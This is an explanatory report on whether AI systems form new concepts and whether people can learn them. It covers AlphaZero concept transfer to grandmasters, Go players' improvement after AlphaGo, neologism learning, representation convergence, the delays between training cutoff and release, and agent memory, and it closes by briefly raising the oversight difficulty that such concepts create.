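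A good concept should also help with many problems and raise new questions. Leonhard Euler wanted to know whether anyone could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, so he counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a place mid-walk must also leave it, so only the start and the end can have an odd number of bridges. All four places in Königsberg had an odd number, so there was no such walk. The same count settles every puzzle of this kind. The zeta function is an even better example because it let people ask about zeros, when before they could only count primes. People therefore supplied the concept needed to state the Riemann hypothesis long before an AI system helped to prove it.

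Asvin G. thinks current AI systems can't do what Euler did, because their concepts stay fixed while they work on a single problem. This seems too strong for a system that writes Lean. It can define something new in a file and use it for the rest of the proof, even though its weights haven't changed. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on almost 1.5 million declarations (definitions, theorems and other named statements), and at least some of them were new. Strictly speaking, each new definition adds a move, but a harder test is whether any of them is useful on other problems, as Euler's count was. Asvin G. regards a concept that helps with only one problem as closer to a trick.

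The Riemann proof is also relevant to Byrnes's claim that a model with fixed weights can't keep building on what it has just worked out. The proof's arguments are far deeper than the rules of any ARC-AGI-3 game. Byrnes could reply that the training data contained nearly all of the underlying concepts, and that Lean and an expert mathematician kept the work on track.

### Definitions and theorems

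David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks that mathematicians reward the wrong things. His main example in *The fall of the theorem economy* is a theorem from one of his own preprints. The proof took only a few pages once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind should exist and finding a way to describe it. Other people later used the language he had invented, and it became part of a 700-page book. One of the definitions also helped him prove a well-known conjecture, and his reputation came from that proof.

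Bessis argues that rewarding mathematicians for proving theorems worked as a way to get new concepts, because someone who proved a major conjecture had almost always found one on the way. If AI can prove major conjectures without new concepts, a proof is no longer good evidence that anyone has found one.

AI could also leave people with fewer occasions to look for new concepts. Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought; mathematicians need a problem that they can't solve without a new concept. On 3 September, Tao (2026) worried that AI might use up such problems. Engineers and weather forecasters can already model fluids well, so a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would matter less than the advances it led to. Tao feared that if AI generated most of the solution, the problem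 might no longer lead to those advances.

There is some direct evidence that AI and people differ in this respect. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions to test AI systems. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that six to eight of them had a correct solution from at least one system. Litt found that the human authors often developed useful new objects and terms in their solutions, while the models "usually just plow ahead". The main ideas in the models' solutions were often unclear. This comparison is better than most because people and models solved the same problems, but it is one expert's impression of ten problems and of models from early 2026.

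Bessis's career also shows why it is too early to judge the autumn proofs. People took years to find out that his definitions were useful, and an early reader of the preprint might have seen only an easy theorem with a long introduction. To test Schneier and his co-author's view properly, one could count how many papers from 2030 use a definition that first appeared in an AI system's proof. The same count for human proofs from 2026 would provide a useful comparison, since most definitions that people introduce probably also go unused.

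Mathematicians could change what they reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving a "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit once reserved for proofs of open problems. Current incentives seem to favour speed. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that people had begun to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others could understand.

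### A system that resembles CRISPR

Outside mathematics, it can be hard even to tell whether a finding is new. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude.

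Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The two groups could also have searched similar databases and found the same thing independently. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help settle how much they guided the search.

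If Mestre is right, people already knew about the system, but it wasn't yet in the scientific literature. Either way, the agents were looking for things that resemble CRISPR, so they already had the concept they needed to recognize what was interesting. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. CRISPR's function was also unknown at first. Researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that bacteria use them to remember and fight off viruses until 2007. The repeats had been in the databases for years by then, but researchers had lacked the idea that bacteria could have an immune memory.

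## Studies of whether people can learn concepts that machines formed

If agents form new concepts first, people can keep up only by learning the concepts from them. Mathematicians are trying to learn from the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody yet knows whether it contains a new concept. Chess and Go are easier to study because programs have played both games better than any person for years and can grade a person's moves before and after a lesson.

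### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned only from games against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help solve a task.

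They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. If $z$ is the list of activations for a position and $v$ is a list of weights, then $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. To find $v$ without knowing what to look for, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse one and looked for the simplest nonzero $v$ that told them apart:

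$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ from the worse one. A small $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the total size of the weights, leaves out activations that don't matter. If $v \cdot z$ stays higher throughout the preferred continuation, it may measure something the plan was meant to achieve, such as more active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things the plan was meant to avoid.

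Most of the candidates were not useful, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another AI system could learn a given concept. This student system was an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

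The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each $v$ from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept the concepts they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so less than 2% of the original candidates survived. The filter can't prove that a concept is new to people, since grandmasters may know an idea that they rarely get to play.

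In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to that same square. The detour weakens the cover around Black's king, although it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade chess players normally avoid. White is better after this trade, but would be lost if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

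### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
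|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would have been rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Based on their published counts, the standard error seems to be at least 0.3, which would make the result less certain, though still encouraging.

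The bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the AI student, had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange, quiet moves from AlphaZero, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think that players this good already look for non-obvious moves. They call the study a proof of concept. A future study could teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and test them on all of them. If scores rose just as much on the untaught half, the players would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts.

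### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go involves far more people, but nobody controlled what they learned. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that astonished professionals. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. From 2017, anyone could study with programs of similar strength.

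*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong program estimated how much the move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

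Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier, and their new moves got better. Before AlphaGo, a move that departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, it was 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorizing the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues checked for that. They found that players also improved in moves that differed from the program's choice, in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, and in moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. These results suggest that the players learned something general, which could be either a new concept or a better feel for good positions.

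Showing that the programs caused the improvement is harder, because every professional experienced the same change at the same time. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, found a partial comparison group in South Korea, where men have to do 18 to 24 months of military service. Conscripts had little access to Go programs, and their play showed no clear improvement, while other Korean professionals improved. But conscripts also had less time to study and could play at most one tournament a month. There were probably few of them, too, which would make an improvement harder to detect.

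Professionals' play hardly improved in the year and a half when they could see AlphaGo's moves but could not query the program. It improved after the release of Leela Zero, which showed the moves it had considered, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and the continuation it predicted. Leela Zero did not explain its moves in words, so players still had to work out why a move was good, although Shin and colleagues describe its output as access to the AI's reasoning.

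*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the sequences of moves that open play in each corner of the Go board. The most common sequence of the AI era was almost unknown before 2017 but soon made up 18.7% of all those played. The strongest players changed most. By 2021, ten sequences accounted for 66.8% of openings by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% by the bottom tenth. This may be because, as Choi and colleagues think, it takes great skill to understand a suggestion that comes without an explanation. Openings also became less varied, as the share made up by the four most common sequences rose from about a tenth to 37%.

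The competitive Go player who writes as TuesdayBornWhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, thinks the 2023 data show only a minimal effect on how well people play. Although a gain of 0.6 points per move sounds small, it would add up to about 18 points over the 30 moves each player makes in the part of the game that Shin and colleagues studied. However, the program estimates winning chances as if both sides would go on to play about as well as it does. An early lead is worth less between people, who make bigger mistakes later.

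Chess did not show the same jump. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players up to 2021 and found that engines based on neural networks had not significantly improved the best players' moves. Strong engines had already been available to top players for about 20 years, so they may have had less left to learn. The world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

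### Teaching a model a new word

Chess and Go players can learn from examples because a board position means the same thing to them and to the program. In most other fields, people would need some way to talk about a machine's concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this requires new words, because people and machines divide up the world differently and familiar words hide the difference. For example, researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. The name suggests that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, but it may track something that only overlaps with it.

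Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, but the description could be very long. They ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Without the word "house", readers also couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This concession makes the paper's position more modest than its title. A doctor in 1850 could have understood "a living thing too small to see that passes from body to body", which contains no new words, but doctors could hardly have managed without a short name for it. Existing words may be enough to introduce a new concept even if they are too clumsy for working with it.

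In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make such words. They first froze all the weights of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and added one new word to its vocabulary. A language model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The new word started with the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept.

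They then trained the new word on examples. To teach it the concept of a single-sentence answer, they took ordinary questions, added "Give me a ~ answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with a one-sentence reply. In its simplest form, the training looks for the embedding $e$ that makes these replies most probable:

$$\min_e \sum_{(x, y)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, e)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the reply and $\theta$ is the frozen weights. Hewitt and colleagues got better results by also training the word to make these replies more likely than the model's usual ones.

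Next, they asked Gemma what the new word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it could often give one. For example, it defined a word trained on incorrect answers as answers with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

Finally, they tested the description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word. Across seven simple concepts, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The description, which a larger model had compiled from Gemma's replies to a dozen questions, closed 83%. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25%.

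One of the synonyms Gemma gave for a new word meaning a single-sentence answer was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model from the same company, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they consistently affect models but seem to people to be unrelated. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" captured the new word's terse tone better than a plain request for a single sentence did.

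The "lack" example also shows a weakness in the final test, which measures whether a description works on a model, not whether a person has learned anything from it. A reader who knew only the phrase "lack answers" would have no idea what to expect. Some descriptions also pass because they exaggerate the concept. The one for incorrect answers called for random words and misspellings, and it produced replies that scored as more wrong than the training examples. A more useful test would be to give people the description and see whether they could then pick out new examples of the concept.

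People had chosen nearly all of these concepts, such as flattery or brevity. The closest to a machine's own concept was "likely", meaning an answer to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. A trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. So Gemma could learn to produce answers that Gemini rated as more probable, but the researchers did not report a description of the concept that people could use.

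Later work has made the exchange less one-sided. In the original method, the model can read the new word but can't write it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers that the model would need to write it. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that when they asked a model about a new word, it sometimes made up further words of its own.

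### Whether good learners end up with the same concepts

People would have less to learn if machines tended to arrive at human concepts by themselves. One reasonable argument that they should is that any system that predicts the world well has to pick up its real regularities, which are the same for people and machines. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points to related evidence that networks that resemble each other also predict activity in human brains.

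Huh and colleagues compared how two networks arrange the same items. Suppose one network reads captions and the other sees the matching pictures. For each of $n$ items, we list the $k$ items that each network treats as most similar, and count how many are on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{text}}(i) \cap N_{\text{image}}(i)|}{k}$$

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a score of 0.135 with 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, which means that the two lists of ten shared between one and two items on average. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a collection that large, the image network might match a car with others in the same pose, while the text network matches it with others of the same make. Agreement between two image networks held up as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues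 conclude that text and image networks share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because they have more pairs of layers from which researchers report the best match. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same items close to each other. Koepke and colleagues think this remaining similarity also reflects broad categories, because the test used only about a thousand items.

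Comparisons with people are rarer. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from six people watching a television series. Models that captured more of the information in the recordings were more similar to language models in overall structure, but not consistently more similar to vision models.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, NeurIPS 2025). They trained simple detectors to tell from the network's activations whether a position involved one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre. The best detectors' accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Accuracy also fell in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, dropping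 from 84% to 72% for knights on strong outposts.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes increasingly alien as it approaches a decision. The results are consistent with that, but the detectors could find only human concepts, not alien ones. The late layers have to produce a decision on a move and may drop information they no longer need, just as a grandmaster's final choice of move doesn't include the reasons for it. The Chess960 result may partly reflect the detectors' training on ordinary chess positions.

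AlphaZero is probably the best test of whether machines and people form the same concepts, because it had no human games to imitate. Earlier researchers found that it had formed recognizable versions of human concepts such as king safety, which supports the argument that good learners in the same world end up with similar ideas. But Schut and colleagues found concepts that were expressed better in its own games than in grandmasters' games. Machines and people therefore seem able to share basic concepts while differing in more advanced ones.

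Average similarity between human and machine concepts may hide the differences that matter for new concepts. A doctor who blamed disease on bad air and one who blamed germs would have agreed about what was a hospital, a fever or a baby. They would have looked almost identical in a comparison based on a thousand everyday pictures and captions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because a machine that can do what no person can may well be using ideas that no person has.

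### Concepts nobody has explained and concepts nobody can learn

None of these studies has shown that people cannot learn a machine concept. The grandmasters did not improve on five of the 13 concepts, but luck alone could explain that. If a lesson doubled a player's chance of solving a puzzle, from 25% to 50%, a test with only four puzzles before and four after would still show no improvement about a third of the time. We would therefore expect four or five apparent failures even if all 13 concepts were equally learnable.

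Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote in 2025 that people had yet to understand the general concept behind AlphaGo's 37th move. Part of the problem may be a shortage of good explainers. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models and found that their explanations of engines' moves often relied on surface features that did not carry over to new continuations.

Sometimes an engine's move may not reflect any concept that people could learn. The engine can rank a move highest because one exact sequence of replies happens to work, and nothing about that sequence may apply to other games. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the sequences engines recommend are often too demanding for most players to carry out. The limit here is players' ability to calculate, which they can get around by using the engine.

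To show that people can't learn a concept, researchers would first need evidence that it is a concept. In the AlphaZero study, an AI student had to use what it learned in positions it had not seen, which is a good test of this. People would then have to fail at the same task despite good teaching and plenty of time. They should also be experts, because a grandmaster may be able to learn a concept that a beginner can't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond what they can do alone.

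Even repeated failure to teach people a concept could mean that nobody has found the right explanation. A reason why no explanation could work would be more convincing evidence that people cannot learn it. For example, a concept might depend on hundreds of small features at once, with no shorter rule that gives nearly the same answers. A person could add up the features on paper and get the right result, but could not see what followed from it in a new case.

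Researchers could look for such a limit by inventing concepts that depend on two features, then four, eight and so on. They would teach each concept to people and to a network, using several methods, and find the point where people can no longer apply it to new examples but the network still can. If a concept from a real system depended on far more features than that, and nobody could simplify it without losing what made it useful, there would be good reason to think people could not learn it. The AlphaZero study can't show how common such concepts are, because its filters kept only the few concepts that a student network learned quickly from examples.

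## What it costs to wait for human-written data

If agents used only concepts that people had formed first, people would not need to learn concepts from machines, but the agents would have to wait for each concept. People have to form the idea, then write enough about it for a model to learn it. The model's training cutoff has to come after that writing, and the developer then has to finish training the model, test it and release it. This last stage is the easiest to measure because developers publish many of their cutoffs and release dates.

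### From cutoff to release

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, dates the announcement to 3 September, 126 days later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a June cutoff and a 1 September release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows a longer gap for the previous version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives two cutoffs because the model's knowledge ends earlier in some domains than in others.

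| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, at best | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some domains | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 to 20 months |

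Gemini is probably not unusual in having more than one cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing what models know, found that several models have multiple partial cutoffs, which may come from different stages of training.

A new release doesn't always bring newer training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives that model the same March cutoff as 3.8 Flash, which came out six weeks later. Claude Fable 5.2 has replaced Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* still lists a June 2026 cutoff for every current model.

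The wait therefore also depends on how often a developer moves the cutoff. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are successive cutoffs, and $r_1$ is the release date of the model with the later one, then text published at a random time between the two cutoffs waits on average

$$(r_1 - c_1) + \frac{c_1 - c_0}{2}$$

Temso (2026), a company that tracks how AI systems describe brands, gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 days before Astra's. Text from those 73 days waited a little over five months on average (about 163 days), and the oldest waited six and a half months.

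The wait used to be much longer. In Temso's table, OpenAI's newest cutoff was September 2024 until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so text from October 2024 took about 14 months to reach an OpenAI model.

### The delay for one method

One convenient example is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the training method that Epoch AI withheld from models in its test. Its paper came out in January 2026, and the test showed which models had information about it.

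GPT-5.6 Sol didn't recall the paper, although its training cutoff came at least two weeks after publication. Neither did Claude Fable 5, whose training data run into January. A later cutoff is evidently not enough. The developer may not have collected the paper, or it may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to recall it.

Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives some idea of how long it takes for enough text to build up. It gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but Anthropic's documentation puts the model's "reliable" cutoff five months earlier, in February 2025. Anthropic lists the same month for both dates for Fable 5, which may be too generous since the model missed a January paper.

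GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both showed signs of having memorized SDPO. The delay for this method was therefore roughly as follows:

| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| People form the idea | unknown |
| People write enough, and a cutoff passes | 3 to 4 months, from January to Astra's cutoff on 30 April |
| OpenAI finishes and releases the model | 4 months, to 3 September |
| Total after publication | 7 to 8 months |

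Some models might have known about SDPO a little sooner. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July, and Claude Opus 5, with a May cutoff, came out between the two Fable models. Even with these models, the delay would have been about six months.

Developers could shorten the second part by having a model turn one important paper into thousands of explanations and exercises, instead of waiting for people to write more. Models would then have written most of the text about the idea, though the idea would still have come from people. A similar approach worked with short passages in SEAL, and Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data include synthetic text from other models.

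The training schedule doesn't affect how long people take to come up with an idea. SDPO combined existing methods and may have taken its inventors months. Germ theory took medicine generations, so another seven months would hardly have mattered.

### Reading the paper instead

An agent with a search tool can read a paper on the day it appears. This removes almost the whole wait after publication, but somebody still has to have the idea and write it down. The agent also has to know there is something to look for. A doctor in 1850 who believed bad air caused childbed fever would have searched for papers about ventilation and missed those about other causes.

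Systems differ in when they search the web. According to Temso, Perplexity searches for every question, and ChatGPT searches when the model or the user triggers it. Claude doesn't browse by default in ordinary chats, and many open-weight models have no web access unless somebody adds it. A model that controls its own searches may not search when it wrongly treats its old concepts as good enough.

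Giving an agent a new paper costs little. At Fable 5.1's prices, loading a 20,000-token paper and storing it for reuse costs 25 cents, and including it in each later call adds half a cent. Rereading cost four times as much with Fable 5, released less than three months earlier. Fifty such papers would fill Fable 5.1's context window, so an agent can't keep all of a field's recent literature in context.

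It is less clear whether the agent can use what it reads. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper, the model still fell short of the original results. Programmers also complain that teaching a model a new version of a software framework through the prompt is inefficient and error-prone. Temso says answers from web searches tend to be more literal and sometimes less accurate than answers from training, but gives no measurements.

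### How quickly people take up new ideas

The reply in the 2023 exchange was that people invent concepts slowly enough for retraining to keep up. The term "vibe coding" is a difficult case for that claim. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for telling an AI system what software you want and accepting its code without reading it closely. Collins Dictionary made it the word of the year that November.

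OpenAI's newest model at the time still had a cutoff of September 2024. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives GPT-5.2's cutoff as 31 August 2025, and TestingCatalog (2025) dates its launch to 11 December. OpenAI's models therefore took about ten months to catch up with a word that was already in the dictionary. Google was slower, as *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, with a cutoff of January 2025, before the term existed. On OpenAI's 2026 schedule, the word would probably have reached a model in five or six months, before the dictionary chose it.

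Other ideas spread slowly enough that models can learn them from human-written data before they become popular. DeepSeek's researchers described GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, in February 2024. It became popular only after they used it to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The training data of a model with a September 2024 cutoff could have covered GRPO before most researchers took an interest in it.

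These two examples can't establish a typical speed, because both ideas are famous, and ideas become famous by spreading. A proper test would take a random sample of terms that first appeared in, say, 2024 papers, and measure how long each took to reach a hundred papers from other groups. Repeating this for earlier years would show whether ideas now spread faster.

Software details can change faster than models do. Google launched its Antigravity agent on 19 May 2026, replaced it on 17 September with a version whose tools had new names, and set the old version to shut down on 5 October. A model with a training cutoff on the launch day and the same 126-day gap between cutoff and release as Astra would have come out 13 days before the interface it had learned was due to shut down. But these changes are facts that an agent can look up, such as the renaming of "write_file" to "write_to_file".

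AI has already sped up some of the writing. For example, an AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof appeared within days. But it isn't clear that AI has helped people form new concepts faster.

If research in a field doubles its pace, a six-month delay will leave a model as far behind as a one-year delay used to. Anthropic's current models have June cutoffs, so their weights contain none of the autumn's mathematics, including the Riemann proof that Claude helped to find.

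### An employee who never learns

The economic case for learning on the job applies even when nobody has coined a new concept. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), compares an agent without lasting memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories.

An amnesiac could do simple office work by following written instructions. But even data entry goes better when the worker recognizes common errors. An employee with normal memory needs to hear only once that two fields are often reversed, but somebody would have to put every such detail into the amnesiac's instructions. Herd reports that supervising an agent this way is as maddening as supervising the amnesiac would be.

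Herd adds that an agent without memory has to pay for the same discovery repeatedly, and may not make it every time. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning to work out how a company's accounts fit together. At Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, that costs $10, or $1,000 if it does this for 100 tasks. Reading a 500-token note instead would cost half a cent per task, or 50 cents for all 100, so memory would save nearly all of the repeated expense.

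This is a strong argument for some kind of memory, but the saving comes from repeated problems. It is a weaker argument for concepts, which are valuable because they help with problems the agent has not met before. The comparison with amnesia also makes current agents sound more helpless than they are, since an agent can keep a thousand pages in its context window while it works and the patient can't keep a hundred in mind.

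Companies now sell several kinds of memory. Google's managed agents, launched in May 2026, keep their working state and files on Google's servers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a "memory bank" that customers pay for by use. A commenter on Herd's essay concluded that ChatGPT's improved memory also works by retrieval, because ChatGPT either knew something from an earlier conversation or didn't. The commenter reasoned that training on those conversations should have left vaguer traces of all of them.

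Another commenter explained why OpenAI was unlikely to train a separate version of the model for each user. A company with one shared model can send a request to any idle machine, but a personal version has to run on a machine that has its weights. Adapters that load quickly might weaken this objection.

Customers can already pay to change a model's weights in a more limited way. In September 2026, Google Cloud added to its web console a preview feature for reinforcement learning on Gemini models. The customer writes a scoring rule, as a program or as instructions for a judging model, tests it on sample prompts, then starts the training and tries out the result. Somebody has to plan and run this training, so it is still far from the way an employee learns throughout the day.

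Notes also need upkeep. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes launch advice that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable, and that users should review them and perhaps delete some. A company with thousands of saved instructions may therefore have to recheck them after each release, although the newer model may no longer need many of them.

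### When waiting would cost the lead

Models that forget everything between tasks are already very capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A developer could sell a lot of such a model's work without giving it any concepts from after its training cutoff.

Many customers are also in no hurry. In November 2026, Temso found that many companies' software still ran on GPT-4o, 37 months after its cutoff, although much newer models were available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that month, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, most businesses would hardly notice a seven-month delay. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*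 also describes, with more alarm, institutions absorbing AI far more slowly than it advances. These points apply less to AI companies, which can start using a new training method as soon as they have tested it.

How far would a cautious developer fall behind? Suppose two developers improve at the same pace, but a share $s$ of that improvement depends on concepts that the cautious one gets $d$ months late. It would then trail by about

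$$s \times d \ \text{months}$$

With SDPO's seven-month delay, the cautious developer would trail by about three weeks if a tenth of its progress depended on new concepts, and by three and a half months if half did. It would trail by four months if 57% did, and by seven months if all of it did. For comparison, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

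Search would reduce the lag further, because agents could use some of the concepts as soon as people published them. On these assumptions, waiting for people seems acceptable for now. A developer that waited would lose the lead in a race where a few weeks matter, but most developers already tolerate larger gaps.

The calculation assumes that both developers eventually get the same concepts. If a rival's agents form useful concepts of their own, the rival may never publish them, leaving no human-written text to wait for. The rival might also use those concepts to do faster research. A developer that improves 20% faster would gain almost five months on the other in two years, and its lead would keep growing. Waiting becomes uncompetitive in this situation, but the experiments so far have not clearly shown that agents can form such concepts.

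The biggest gap in the data is the value of $s$, because nobody has measured how much of AI's progress, or of any other valuable work, depends on concepts less than a year old. Comparing old and new models doesn't help, because the newer ones usually differ in size and training as well as in cutoff. A developer could find out by training the same model twice, with cutoffs a year apart, giving both versions a search tool, and comparing them on work from the months after the later cutoff. The difference in their performance would show how much it helps to have newer concepts in the weights when an agent can also look things up. Some developers now publish too little information for this calculation. By November, Google had not published a cutoff for either of its Gemini 4 models.

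## What happens to oversight when agents learn and coin concepts

A developer whose agents learned from concepts of their own might pull ahead of one that waited for people to invent them. But its agents would also be harder to oversee, meaning harder for people to understand, judge and correct. Any learning after release causes some of this difficulty, even if an agent learns only something as ordinary as where a company files its invoices. New concepts add to the difficulty because people can't readily check an idea they don't have.

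### Tests that go out of date

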